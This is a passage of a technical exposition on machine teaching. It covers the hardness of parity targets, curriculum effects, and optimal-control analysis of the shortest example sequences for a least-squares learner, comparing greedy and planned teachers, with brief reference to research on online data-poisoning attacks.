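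### Targets that random data barely teach

All the gains so far concern linear models, which a gradient learner can eventually learn from random data. For some targets, though, it makes almost no progress on random inputs. The standard example is the *parity function*. The input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner must find which k bits matter.

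With d = 100 and k = 5, a few dozen random examples usually contain enough information to identify the right set of bits, because there are about 75 million possible sets and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. If there is no noise, Gaussian elimination finds the right set quickly from a little over d examples. But a gradient learner works with averages over examples, and on uniformly random inputs the average product of the label with any single bit is zero, whether or not that bit matters. The average product is also zero for every combination of bits except the right one.

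The formal version of this argument uses *statistical queries*, in which a learner can request only averages over the data, with limited precision. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, give the known complexity of learning a parity this way from uniform inputs as d^Ω(k), or at least d raised to a power proportional to k. Such bounds show only that each algorithm fails on some parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, go further for networks with one hidden layer, proving that gradient descent with small perturbations fails on any fixed parity above a minimal size, including the product of all the bits.

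Different inputs make the problem easy. If an input has a single −1, the label is −1 exactly when that bit is one of the k. A teacher who can choose any input could therefore reveal the whole set with d examples. Random inputs can do something similar if their bits are mostly +1. When each bit has mean m, the covariance between the label and a bit is m^(k−1)(1 − m²) if the bit is one of the k, and zero otherwise. For k = 5 and m = 0.98, the nonzero covariance is about 0.037, which a learner can detect.

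Medvedev and colleagues prove this formally. Half of their training inputs are uniform, and in the other half each bit is −1 with probability 1/d. An efficient algorithm learns any parity to a fixed accuracy from about d² log d such examples, even if a constant fraction of the labels (less than half) is wrong. The result holds for any test distribution. That algorithm doesn't use gradient descent. They also prove a version for gradient descent on a two-layer network, but it trains the layers one after the other, adds a penalty on the weights, and uses k to set its initial weights. In their experiments, ordinary gradient descent also worked.

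Unlike the greedy teacher, whoever chooses this distribution doesn't need to know the target. Medvedev and colleagues insist that the distribution not depend on the target, because the inputs could otherwise encode the answer. They prove that a specially built network could then decode the inputs, ignore the labels and still learn any function that a small circuit computes, which they call a form of "cheating". Goldman and Kearns ruled out agreed codes between teacher and learner for the same reason.

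The order of the examples can also affect how many steps training takes. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, compare two learners trained on the same mixture of data. Most inputs are uniform, and a small fraction are sparse, meaning mostly +1. One learner trains on the sparse inputs first and then on everything, while the other gets random batches throughout. The first learns any parity of fixed size k in about d steps. The second needs at least about d^(1+δ) steps if k is 6 or more and the sparse fraction is no larger than about d^(−3−δ), for some positive δ.

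This separation is proved, but under rather special conditions. The positive result trains the layers separately and uses an unusual loss built on the covariance. The lower bound applies to gradient descent with added noise and very large batches. Taken literally with d = 100 and δ = 1, this bound would mean one sparse input in 100 million and batches of 10^16 examples. Each step uses a whole batch, so the saving in steps doesn't directly give a teaching time. Collecting enough sparse inputs from the mixture may take far more examples than the learner sees.

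Abbe and colleagues ran experiments closer to ordinary training, in which a network with four hidden layers learned the product of 5 bits out of 100. A curriculum that started with sparse inputs saved the most examples when 1% of the data was sparse, but it increased the number of steps when half was sparse. A million examples were enough to learn the target even with uniform inputs. For targets that add several products together, the curriculum mostly helped with the smallest product, and in one case it hardly helped.

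Medvedev and colleagues argue that the mixture of inputs matters but their order does not. The two positions can be reconciled by considering how common sparse inputs are. If they are common, a random batch already contains enough of them for the learner to identify which bits matter. If they are very rare, the learner has to train on them separately, and putting them first is one way to do that.

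A teacher can also break up the task by giving extra labels. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write out the intermediate steps of a parity calculation. They then remove the steps from the training data one at a time until the network gives the answer directly. They prove that this works for a simplified one-layer transformer with linear attention and a fixed nonlinear part, although learning the same parities directly from inputs and answers is computationally hard. In their experiments on a related task, simulating simple machines that change state with each input, the networks became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input as they wrote out fewer steps.

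*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a similar gain for functions that chain k look-ups in tables of size N. Any statistical-query learner limited to polynomial computation needs N^Ω(k) examples if it sees only the final answers. A transformer needs a number polynomial in N and k if it trains on a curriculum in which the chains double in length at each stage. As with the intermediate steps for parity, the teacher supplies answers to easier questions, so it does more than choose among examples of the original task.

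In the table, d is the number of weights or input bits. The rows on linear models assume squared loss, features of length 1 and a small step size η.

| Setting | Random data | Chosen data | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, noisy labels | About 1/ε² steps | log(1/ε)/η steps with honest labels | Removing the noise changes the rate; choosing features improves the constant |
| Linear model, honest labels, even features | d·log(1/ε)/η steps | log(1/ε)/η steps | Every example points along the error |
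| Linear model, honest labels, uneven features | Up to κ²·log(1/ε)/η steps | log(1/ε)/η steps | The teacher reaches neglected directions |
| Linear model, pool of d perpendicular features | d·log(1/ε)/η steps | Nearly the same if all weights are equally wrong; log(1/ε)/η if one is | Leaving out examples the learner no longer needs |
| Parity of k bits, different inputs | d^Ω(k) in statistical queries | About d² log d examples, with a special algorithm | Biased inputs show which bits matter |
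| Parity of k ≥ 6 bits, same mixture in a different order | At least about d^(1+δ) steps | About d steps | Rare sparse inputs come first |
| Chain of k look-ups | N^Ω(k) examples | Polynomial in N and k | Answers to shorter chains |

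## What does the shortest possible teaching sequence look like?

A greedy teacher usually beats random data, but its sequence may not be the shortest. Lessard and colleagues study the shortest sequence for the least-squares learner, again with the limits R_x on features and R_y on labels. It has no known formula at a fixed step size, so they let the step size shrink towards zero. The learner's path then becomes a smooth curve, which lets them use optimal control theory.

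### Continuous time

Each example moves the model by η(y − w·x)x. If one step counts as η units of time, then for very small η the model moves with velocity

dw/dt = (y − w·x)x,

and the teacher chooses x and y afresh at every moment. Let t_f be the shortest time in which the model can reach the target. A learner with a small step size needs about t_f/η examples, so at η = 0.01 one unit of time is 100 examples. This is why the product ηT in the first section settled near 1.5 as the steps got smaller.

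The speed depends on where the model is and which way the teacher wants to move it. Take R_x = R_y = 1 and a model at (1, 0). The example x = (−1, 0) with the label 1 gives an error of 2 and moves the model towards the origin at speed 2. With x = (0, 1) and the same label, the model moves sideways at speed 1. The teacher can move it away from the origin at a speed of at most 0.25, using x = (0.5, 0). A longer x doesn't help, because it brings the prediction closer to the highest allowed label and so shrinks the error. At x = (1, 0) the error is zero and the model doesn't move.

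### The label can stay at its limit

The teacher seems to have two choices at every moment, the features and the label, but can do without the second. Take any permitted example (x, y) and replace it with (ax, R_y), which has its features on the same line and its label at the upper limit. The two examples move the model identically if

(R_y − a w·x)a = y − w·x.

The left side exceeds the right by R_y − y at a = 1 and falls short of it by R_y + y at a = −1. Neither quantity is ever negative, so the two sides must be equal for some a from −1 to 1. Because |a| ≤ 1, ax respects the limit on features. The argument holds for single steps of any size as well as in continuous time, so there is always a shortest sequence in which every example has the same label.

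Suppose the learner is at (0, 1), the target is (1, 0), and the teacher wants to show x = (0.6, −0.8) with its honest label, 0.6. Scaling x by a, which is about 0.838 here, gives the shorter example (0.503, −0.670). With the label 1, this example produces the same step, although its honest label would be 0.503. A teacher who labels every example 1 can therefore imitate any other teacher step by step, including an honest one.

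### How fast can a teacher enlarge the model?

One case is simple enough to solve by hand. The calculation does not appear in Lessard and colleagues' paper, and it needs only the formula for the velocity. The squared length of the model changes at the rate

d‖w‖²/dt = 2(y − w·x)(w·x).

For a given label y, the product on the right is largest when the prediction w·x is y/2, where it equals y²/2. So ‖w‖² cannot grow faster than R_y²/2, whatever examples the teacher shows and however many weights the model has.

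To reach that rate, the teacher needs an example on which the model predicts R_y/2. No such example exists while ‖w‖ is below R_y/(2R_x), because w·x is at most R_x‖w‖. Until then, the teacher does best by showing features of length R_x in the direction of w, which makes ‖w‖ grow at the rate R_x(R_y − R_x‖w‖).

Now let both limits be 1 and take the learner from the origin to (1, 0). Write r for the length of the model. Until r reaches 0.5, it grows no faster than 1 − r, so this part takes at least ln 2, or 0.693 units of time. After that r² has to rise from 0.25 to 1 at a rate of at most 0.5, which takes at least another 1.5. No path from the origin to any model of length 1 can therefore take less than

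ln 2 + 3/2 = 2.193.

The straight path meets this lower bound exactly, so it is optimal. The teacher shows x = (1, 0) with the label 1 until the model reaches (0.5, 0), then shows x = (1/(2r), 0) with the same label. This second stage keeps the prediction at 0.5 while the features shrink from length 1 to 0.5. At η = 0.01, the path becomes 69 examples of full length followed by 150 shorter ones, 219 in all. With honest labels, a teacher would need 459 examples just to come within 0.01 of the target.

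The same reasoning gives the time from the origin to any target of length at least R_y/(2R_x):

t_f = 2‖w*‖²/R_y² + (ln 2 − ½)/R_x².

For long targets the first term dominates, so the time grows with the square of the target's length and the limit on features has little effect. If both limits are 1, a target of length 10 takes about 200 units of time, or 20,000 examples at η = 0.01.

Shrinking a model is much quicker than growing it, because the error on an example that points back towards the origin increases with the model's length. Shrinking a model from length 16 to length 8 along a straight line takes ln(17/9), or 0.64, units of time, while growing it back takes 384 units. At η = 0.01, that is 64 examples to shrink the model and 38,400 to grow it back.

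Straight-line distance is therefore a poor guide to how much teaching remains. The point (0, 1) is further from the target (1, 0) than the origin is, yet Lessard and colleagues computed a teaching time of 1.52 from (0, 1) and 2.19 from the origin. From (0, 2.5), which is further still, the time is 1.53. Models at (0, 1) and (0, 2.5) are already long enough, so the teacher mostly has to turn them, which is faster than lengthening them.

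### The remaining time as a function of the model

When the teacher has to turn the model as well, a limit on its length no longer settles the matter. Let V(w) be the shortest time from w to the target. The first section gave a recursion for the number of steps remaining, and V obeys the continuous version of it. Under the best example, the remaining time falls by exactly one unit for every unit that passes:

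the smallest value of ∇V(w)·(y − w·x)x over all permitted examples is −1,

with V(w*) = 0. Here ∇V(w) is the list of rates at which V changes with each weight. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. In the worked case V(w) is 2(1 − ‖w‖²) for models between (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), so ∇V(w) is −4w.

A solution gives a feedback policy and a proof that the policy is optimal. Liberzon (2011) shows in a textbook on optimal control that a smooth function that satisfies the equation everywhere and has the right value at the target must be the true minimum. But the equation is hard to solve, and V isn't always smooth. If the target is (1, 0) and the learner starts directly across the origin from it, for example at (−2, 0), passing above the origin takes exactly as long as passing below it. V has a crease along the line of such starting points, and ∇V does not exist there.

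### The maximum principle

Lev Pontryagin and his students in the Soviet Union developed another method in the 1950s, the *maximum principle*, which follows one path at a time. It replaces the full function V with a single vector p(t), the *co-state*, which changes as the model moves. Wherever V is smooth, the co-state of a shortest path equals ∇V at the current model, so it shows how a small change in each weight would affect the remaining time. Liberzon compares it to a shadow price in economics. When the model in the worked case is at (0.8, 0), p is (−3.2, 0). Raising the first weight by 0.01 there would save about 0.032 units of time, or about three examples at η = 0.01.

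The *Hamiltonian* combines the model, the co-state and the example in one number:

H = (y − w·x)(p·x) + 1.

The first term is the rate at which the example changes the remaining time, and the 1 is the rate at which time passes. H is therefore the rate at which an example wastes time. Every shortest path has a co-state that satisfies three conditions:

1. The model moves by dw/dt = (y − w·x)x from w0 to w*, and the co-state moves by dp/dt = (p·x)x.
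2. At every moment, no permitted example has a lower H than the one the teacher shows.
3. That lowest value of H is always zero.

The first condition fixes where the model starts and ends but not the co-state's initial value, p(0), which the teacher has to find. Once the teacher has p(0), the second condition determines which example to show, except in one case described below.

Liberzon uses the opposite signs, so the best input maximizes H, which explains the name. His version also multiplies the 1 in H by a constant, which can be zero in degenerate problems. The constant can't be zero here, because that would require the smallest value of (y − w·x)(p·x) to be zero with a nonzero p, and the teacher can always make this product negative by choosing a short x with p·x positive and the label −R_y.

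Since the label can stay at R_y, the second and third conditions reduce to a single requirement:

the smallest value of (R_y − w·x)(p·x) over all x of length at most R_x is −1.

The principle also applies beyond teaching with chosen examples. In *First-Order Optimization as Minimum-Time Control*, Mudrik, Kaminer and Khargonekar (2026) keep the objective fixed and let the controller choose how to combine the gradients seen so far. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) applies the principle to training schedules, using a few variables that summarize the learning process. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) applies it to the choice of training text.

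### Five regimes

Lessard and colleagues sort the solutions into five regimes by the relative positions of w and p. The label is R_y in all five.

| Regime | Model and co-state | Features the teacher shows | How the model moves | Next regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | w is at the origin | Length R_x, opposite to p | Leaves the origin | III |
| II | w and p point the same way | Length R_x, opposite to w | Straight towards the origin | I |
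| III | w and p point opposite ways, ‖w‖ at most R_y/(2R_x) | Length R_x, along w | Straight outwards | IV |
| IV | w and p point opposite ways, ‖w‖ above R_y/(2R_x) | Any permitted x with w·x = R_y/2 | Outwards, possibly turning | None |
| V | w and p are not on one line | Length R_x, in the plane of w and p | Along a curve | None |

In regimes II, III and IV, the co-state lies along the model, so to first order the remaining time depends only on the model's length. In regime II, a longer model would increase the remaining time, so the teacher shrinks the model as fast as possible. In regimes III and IV, a longer model would reduce the remaining time, so the teacher enlarges the model as fast as possible, using the same examples as in the worked case. The worked case begins in regime I, passes through regime III and ends in regime IV.

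The allowed transitions follow from these movements. A model in regime II heads straight for the origin, passes through it, and comes out on the other side in regime III, because p still points the way it did before. When the model's length passes R_y/(2R_x), regime IV begins and lasts until the target. A path can also start partway along this chain, or end early if it meets the target. (The paper misprints a few details: at the origin the model moves against p, not along it, and in regime II the co-state's velocity points along w, not against it.)

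Regime IV is the case where the second condition does not fully determine the example. It fixes the prediction at R_y/2 but not the component of x perpendicular to w, which rotates the model. ‖w‖² grows at rate R_y²/2 whatever the teacher chooses for that component, so the remaining time depends only on the lengths of the model and the target.

Regime V covers most starting points. The vector x is the sum of a part along w, a part perpendicular to w within the plane of w and p, and a part perpendicular to that plane. The last part doesn't affect (R_y − w·x)(p·x) and only uses up some of the allowed length R_x. The product is linear in the second part, so it is smallest when that part is as long as R_x allows. The best x therefore lies in the plane and has length R_x, which leaves only its angle to find. Lessard and colleagues do this numerically.

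For instance, suppose both limits are 1, the model is at (0, 1) and the co-state is (−0.392, 0.392), so that moving right and moving down save equal amounts of time. The best x is (0.5, −0.866), which lowers the remaining time at a rate of 1. The diagonal x, (0.707, −0.707), lowers it at a rate of only 0.947. The best x points more towards the origin because the model's error is larger in that direction, and a larger error moves the model faster.

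A path in regime V never enters another regime, and a path in another regime never enters V. A short argument for this, which Lessard and colleagues do not give, uses the symmetry of the problem. Rotating the start, the target and all the examples about the origin changes nothing in the equations. As with angular momentum in physics, this symmetry keeps one quantity constant along every path that satisfies the conditions. In two dimensions the quantity is

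w₁p₂ − w₂p₁.

It is zero when w and p lie on one line, as in regimes I to IV, and nonzero in regime V.

### Two dimensions are enough

Lessard and colleagues prove that at least one shortest path lies in a plane through the origin, however many weights the model has. If the starting weights w0 and the target weights w* do not lie on one line through the origin, that plane is the one containing both.

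In regimes I, II and III the path is a straight line through the origin. In regime V, x stays in the plane of w and p, and both vectors change only in the direction of x, so neither can leave the plane. Regime IV needs a separate argument, because there the model can move through other dimensions without taking longer to reach the target. Lessard and colleagues replace such a path with one that stays in the plane. In this new path, the teacher first turns the model towards the target as fast as the limit on features allows, and then moves it straight outwards. The new path takes as long as the old one because both increase ‖w‖² at the same rate.

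How far the teacher can turn a model without adding time depends on how much the model's length has to grow. With both limits at 1, growth from length 0.5 to length 1 takes 1.5 units of time, and the teacher can turn the model by up to √3 − π/3 radians, or about 39 degrees, during that time. (The last line of the paper's formula for this angle leaves out a factor of R_y/2.) So if the target is (1, 0), all starting models of length 0.3 that point within 39 degrees of it need the same time to reach it.

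Under the theorem, a problem with a million weights is no harder than one with two, because the shortest time depends only on the lengths of the starting and target models and the angle between them. Moving between two perpendicular models of length 1 takes at least 1.52 units of time in any number of dimensions. With random features and honest labels, by contrast, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights.

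This argument works only if the input set extends equally far in all directions. If each feature has its own limit, or if the teacher must choose from a pool, rotating the problem changes which examples are available.

### Candidates and shortest paths

The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Every shortest path satisfies them, but so do some longer ones, much as the slope of a function is zero at every smooth local minimum, not just the lowest. The teacher therefore still has to compare the paths that satisfy the conditions.

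Lessard and colleagues show this for the start (−2, 1) and the target (1, 0), with both limits at 1. They use a *shooting method*, which guesses the initial co-state p(0), runs the equations forward and checks where the model ends up. In a plane, p(0) has two components, but the third condition fixes its length once its direction is known, so the search covers only one angle. Two directions lead to the target, along paths that pass the origin on opposite sides. Lessard and colleagues report times of 2.58 and 3.26 for these paths. At η = 0.01, a teacher who chose the slower path would use about 68 more examples than necessary.

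A third path also satisfies all the conditions, although the paper doesn't list it. The model goes straight to the origin, leaves it in the opposite direction, and turns towards the target in regime IV. Reaching the origin takes ln(1 + √5), or 1.17 units, and the rest takes 2.19, as in the worked case, for a total of 3.37. A shooting method can easily miss this path because the path requires p(0) to point exactly along w0, and the conditions don't determine which way to turn in regime IV.

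The path through the origin is not the fastest even when the learner starts close to it. From (−0.1, 0) to (1, 0), the straight path through the origin takes ln 1.1 + 2.193, or 2.288 units of time. If the teacher instead shows x = (0.839, 0.544) with the label 1 for 0.768 units, the model moves in a straight line past the origin to a point of length 0.5, about 39 degrees away from the target's direction. Growing the model to length 1 in Regime IV then takes 1.5 units, and turning it through those 39 degrees adds no time. The total is 2.268, or about two fewer examples at η = 0.01.

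The saving is small, but by the principle of optimality it rules out a family of paths. A learner that starts further left on the same axis and heads straight for the origin passes through (−0.1, 0), from which there is a shorter way to finish. So for the target (1, 0), no shortest path from any of those starting points runs through the origin, although such a path satisfies the maximum principle from all of them.

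Comparing candidates also assumes that a shortest path exists. Liberzon illustrates the danger with Perron's paradox: if there were a largest positive whole number, it would have to be 1, because squaring any other gives a larger one. The reasoning is valid, but no largest whole number exists. Similarly, a teaching problem could have no shortest path if the learner could reach the target model at any time after some moment but not at that moment itself.

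Filippov's theorem, which Liberzon states, guarantees that a shortest path to any reachable target exists under two conditions. The first is that the velocities available at each model form a closed, bounded and convex set, where convex means that switching rapidly between two examples achieves nothing that a single example could not. The second is that no sequence of examples sends the model to infinity in finite time. The least-squares learner meets the first condition at every w, as one can check from the formula, and the second because the growth of ‖w‖² is limited. The teacher can also reach any target in finite time, if necessary by going through the origin, so a shortest path always exists and is among the candidates.

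## How are the shortest sequences computed, and how far does greedy teaching fall short?

The maximum principle gives conditions for a shortest path but no general formula, so Lessard and colleagues compute their sequences numerically. They compare two solvers, which plan the whole sequence, against two simpler teachers, which choose one example at a time. With both limits at 1 and η = 0.01, the greedy teacher needs 219 examples to move the learner from (0, 1) to (1, 0), while the best plan needs 151.

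### Planning the whole sequence

*NLP*, short for nonlinear programming, works with the learner's actual steps. The teacher fixes T and uses a solver to find T feature vectors and the T models they produce. Each model must follow from the previous one by a gradient step, no feature vector may be longer than R_x, and the last model must be w*. The solver only has to satisfy these constraints, with nothing to minimize. Because the label can stay at R_y and the path can stay in a plane, there are 4T unknowns however many weights the model has.

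A binary search then looks for the smallest T at which the solver succeeds. This works because a teacher who can finish in T steps can also finish in T + 1 by adding an example whose features are all zero, which doesn't change the learner. For the task above, the search could start with the lower bound of 71 from the first section and an upper bound of 172, which the straight-line teacher described below achieves. It would then need about seven solves.

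The constraints are not convex, however, so the solver can fail at some T even if a sequence of that length exists. NLP's counts are therefore the best known, but they haven't been proven minimal. The published paper gives two different counts for several tasks. From (0, 2.5) at η = 0.4, a table lists 5 examples, while a figure shows 4. From (0, 1) at η = 0.001, the two counts are 1,499 and 1,515. Solvers accept small violations of the constraints, which might explain a 1% difference over more than a thousand steps.

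*CNLP* solves the continuous-time problem instead. It represents the path by the model and the example at 100 moments, links neighboring moments by the equation for the velocity, and minimizes the total time t_f. The last section's conversion then gives the teaching time,

T ≈ t_f/η.

For the target (1, 0) and starting points (0, 1), (0, 2.5) and (−1.5, 0.5), CNLP finds times of 1.52, 1.53 and 2.59. Dividing these times by the step size η = 0.01 predicts 152, 153 and 259 examples, and NLP finds sequences of 151, 153 and 259. The approximation is less accurate for large steps. At η = 0.4, it predicts 3.8 examples from (0, 1), while NLP finds a sequence of 3.

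Lessard and colleagues timed both solvers on an ordinary laptop:

| Start | NLP, η = 0.4 | NLP, η = 0.02 | NLP, η = 0.001 | CNLP, any small η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 steps, 0.013 s | 75 steps, 0.14 s | 1,499 steps, 59 s | 4.1 s |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 steps, 0.008 s | 76 steps, 0.11 s | 1,519 steps, 53 s | 2.4 s |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 6 steps, 0.012 s | 128 steps, 0.63 s | 2,570 steps, 310 s | 2.1 s |

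When η falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the sequences become 20 times as long and NLP's run time grows by a factor of 420 to 490, roughly with the square of the sequence length T. If that trend continued, NLP would take between two and ten hours at η = 0.0001. CNLP would still take a few seconds, because it uses 100 moments regardless of η.

CNLP returns a curve, but the teacher needs a list of examples. If the teacher uses the examples that the curve prescribes at times 0, η, 2η and so on, the learner ends up near the target but not on it, because its straight steps only approximate the curve. Lessard and colleagues consider this a real obstacle to using CNLP as a teacher. CNLP is better suited to estimating the teaching time.

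The shooting method from the last section also works in continuous time. Finding the best example at each moment is easy, because in regime V the choice depends on a single angle and the function to minimize has zero slope at no more than four points. The hard part is still finding every initial co-state that leads to the target.

### Choosing one example at a time

Like the greedy teacher, the *straight-line teacher* looks only one step ahead, but it can use only features that point along the line from the model to the target. It moves the model as far along that line as the limits allow.

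| Start, with target (1, 0) and η = 0.01 | NLP | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 151 | 172 | 219 |
| (0, 2.5) | 153 | 166 | 241 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 259 | 305 | 310 |

The greedy teacher uses 45%, 58% and 20% more examples than NLP. It also uses more than the straight-line teacher every time, even though it could have chosen any example that the straight-line teacher shows. Each greedy step brings the learner at least as close to the target as a straight-line step from the same model would, but it can leave the learner at a model from which the target takes more examples to reach.

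The straight-line counts are easy to check. Let u be the unit vector from the start to the target, and let q = w·u. If both limits are 1, the model moves along the line at speed 1 − q while q is at most ½, and at speed 1/(4q) after that. If q starts at q₀, below ½, and ends at q₁, above ½, the trip takes

ln(2(1 − q₀)) + 2q₁² − ½

units of time. From (0, 1) to (1, 0), q goes from −0.707 to 0.707, which gives 1.728 units, or 173 examples at η = 0.01.

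### Why greedy teaching starts fast and then stalls

The *reachable set* for one step consists of all the models that a single example can produce from the current one. Its shape explains much of the greedy teacher's trouble. Take a model of length r, again with both limits at 1, and a direction at an angle φ from straight outwards. The longest step in that direction is

η(1 − r cos φ) if r cos φ is at most ½, and η/(4r cos φ) otherwise.

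At r = 8 and η = 0.01, the model can move 0.09 towards the origin, 0.01 sideways and only 0.0003 outwards, so it sits close to the outward edge of its reachable set. Lessard and colleagues call the outward direction compressed, and find that the greedy teacher tends to bring the learner to points where the target lies in that direction.

On the path from (0, 1) to (1, 0) with η = 0.1, NLP uses 14 examples and the greedy teacher uses 21. Working through the greedy rule step by step shows that the first ten examples reduce the distance to the target from 1.41 to about 0.34. The model is then close to (0.66, 0.04), almost on the line between the origin and the target, and has to move away from the origin to reach the target. This remaining quarter of the distance takes 11 more examples.

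The features shrink in this final stage, as they did on the straight path outwards in the previous section. Lessard and colleagues also found that, on the task that starts at (−1.5, 0.5), both simple teachers end with short feature vectors, while NLP and CNLP use full-length ones throughout.

The maximum principle gives another way to see the mistake. For small steps, the greedy teacher chooses the example that minimizes

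(y − w·x)((w − w*)·x).

The time-optimal teacher minimizes the same expression with the co-state p in place of w − w*. Greedy teaching is therefore optimal if p always points in the same direction as the remaining error, w − w*. This happens on the path from the origin to (1, 0), where both vectors point away from the target. On most other paths their directions differ, and the greedy teacher gives too little weight to how hard it will be to lengthen w again later.

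This problem disappears when labels can take any value, because the learner can then reach any model, including the target, in one step. When label values are limited, the target usually takes many steps to reach. The greedy teacher then has to rank intermediate models by their straight-line distance to the target, which is a poor guide to how many steps remain.

### How the gap grows with the size of the model

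To show that the gap between greedy and optimal teaching has no upper limit, Lessard and colleagues scale up a task in which the learner's weights turn by 90 degrees and change in length by a factor of two. Both the preprint and the published version list starts from (0, 1) to (0, 8) and targets from (2, 0) to (16, 0), so the weights double in length. The two columns must have been swapped, because the reported numbers of examples are too small for that direction. With both limits at 1, one step can raise ‖w‖² by at most η/(2 − η), which is 1/199 at η = 0.01. Going from length 1 to length 2 raises ‖w‖² by 3, which takes at least 597 examples, but the paper reports 148.

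With the start and target exchanged, the same calculation of straight-line times gives 162, 331, 869 and 2,852 examples for the four tasks, close to the paper's counts of 161, 330, 867 and 2,849. The table below therefore shows the tasks in this direction. The fixed-angle column comes from a separate calculation, explained below.

| Task at η = 0.01 | NLP | Fixed angle | Straight line | Greedy | Greedy ÷ NLP |
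|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) to (0, 1) | 148 | 155 | 161 | 233 | 1.6 |
| (4, 0) to (0, 2) | 221 | 227 | 330 | 721 | 3.3 |
| (8, 0) to (0, 4) | 292 | 295 | 867 | 2,667 | 9.1 |
| (16, 0) to (0, 8) | 346 | 348 | 2,849 | 10,581 | 30.6 |

Lessard and colleagues describe the ratios as growing exponentially, which is fair from row to row, but each row doubles the scale of the task. The greedy count rises by factors of 3.1, 3.7 and 4.0, and a fourfold rise per doubling of scale is quadratic growth. NLP's count rises more and more slowly.

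Both trends follow from the equation for the velocity. Start with the optimum. When the model is much longer than 1, the label hardly matters, because predictions can be far larger than any label the teacher may give. Suppose the teacher shows features of length 1 at an angle φ from the direction of the origin. The logarithm of the model's length then falls at the rate cos²φ, and the model turns at the rate sin φ cos φ. These rates don't depend on the model's length or direction, so the teacher can do no better than keep one angle all the way. To halve the length and turn by a right angle in time t, the teacher needs

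t cos²φ = ln 2 and t sin φ cos φ = π/2.

Dividing one by the other gives tan φ = 2.27, so φ is about 66 degrees, and the time is

t = ln 2 + (π/2)²/ln 2 = 4.25.

At η = 0.01 this is about 425 examples, however long the model is. For shorter models the same path takes less time, because the label adds to the error and so to the speed. For a start of length 2a, the exact time along this path is

6.14 ln((1 + 0.807a)/(1 + 0.404a)),

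which gives the fixed-angle counts in the table. They are never more than seven examples above NLP's. On these tasks, most of what the solver gains over the greedy teacher can thus be had from a rule with a single number in it.

The same method gives the greedy teacher's path. For long models, the greedy choice of x lies halfway between the directions of w and the error w − w*. An example in that direction shortens both vectors at the same rate, so the difference between their lengths stays constant. For a learner that goes from (2a, 0) to (0, a), this path reaches the line between the origin and the target at a length of about 0.38a. The model is then much shorter than the target, and the teacher has to lengthen it again at the slow rate derived in the last section. This lengthening takes about 1.71a² units of time, or 171a² examples at η = 0.01. For a = 8 the estimate is 10,900, within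 about 3% of the computed count.

The straight line also dips below the target's length, but only to 0.89a, and its time grows as 0.4a². The best path never dips below the target's length, so the learner doesn't have to regain any.

### When the learner leaves the planned path

NLP and CNLP produce open-loop sequences, so they are vulnerable to the numerical drift mentioned in the first section. The greedy and straight-line teachers check the learner's current model before each example, so they correct any deviation.

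For the least-squares learner the danger is limited. Suppose two learners receive the same example but their models differ by a vector δ. After the step, they differ by

δ − η(x·δ)x.

As long as ηR_x² is at most 2, this is never longer than δ, so errors can add up but the learner does not magnify them. An error of 0.01 in the starting model causes an error of at most 0.01 in the final model. If the real step size is 1% larger than the teacher assumes, the final error is at most 1% of the length of the planned path, or about 0.015 for the path from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Ordinary rounding error over a few thousand steps would be far too small to notice. This guarantee does not hold for learners with a non-convex loss, because a gradient step can push two nearby models further apart.

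To correct errors, Lessard and colleagues suggest computing a path with CNLP and then following it by *model predictive control*. At each step, the teacher reads the learner's current model, plans a short sequence that keeps it near the path, shows only the first example, and plans again. They take the idea from controllers for small-scale autonomous race cars and leave it for future work. It would also solve CNLP's conversion problem, because the planner would choose actual examples for the learner's actual steps.

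A full feedback policy may also be feasible to compute for this learner. Because the problem is two-dimensional, a table giving the remaining time for each combination of the model's length and its angle to the target would work for a model with any number of weights. Lessard and colleagues name numerical methods that could fill in this table but do not try them in their paper.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also tested re-planning on a related problem in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). Here an attacker can only alter each training example as it arrives, and tries to minimize a total penalty. Each step adds a penalty that grows with the size of the change and the learner's distance from the target. In one test, the learner tracked the centers of two clusters of points at −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted the learner to place them at −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, the total penalty was 3,643 with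 no interference, 3,372 with a greedy attacker, and 1,265 with an attacker who planned 100 steps ahead and re-planned after every step. An attacker who knew all the future data did only slightly better, at 1,256.

The planner made large changes early and small ones later. On seven of ten real datasets, it could look 80 steps ahead and matched the attacker who knew the future. On the other three it could look only 20 steps ahead, and its behavior fell between greedy and optimal. A planner that looks one step ahead is greedy. Planning is slow, and Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for 300 steps, or nearly five minutes per example.

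Greedy choices can sometimes work well. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) study an attacker who changes only the labels to hold the learner near a target over the long run. Their greedy attacker also looks just one step ahead, but it multiplies the benefit of that step by a weight they tune in advance. For a linear learner and a simple nonlinear one, its average cost was only slightly above that of an attacker who knew all the future data.

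The weight probably explains much of the disagreement. With a small step size, changing one example moves the learner very little, but the effect lasts for many steps. A greedy attacker who counts this benefit only once will conclude that it doesn't justify the penalty for changing the example. For the linear learner, Margiotta and colleagues set the weight to roughly the number of steps over which the effect lasts. No such weight can fix the greedy teacher in the minimum-time problem, because examples there carry no penalty to balance against the benefit. That teacher fails because it measures progress by distance instead of remaining time.

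### Long sequences from a fixed pool

None of these solvers works directly for a teacher who must choose from a pool, because NLP and CNLP adjust each feature vector continuously and a pool contains only separate items. *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* (Sen, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues, 2020) optimizes probabilities instead of examples. Its learner is a neural network with one hidden layer that learns to pronounce written English words. The teacher shows it 10,000 words, one at a time, from a pool of 200 or 1,000. With 1,000 words there are 10^30,000 possible sequences. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had searched over sequences of 60 examples.

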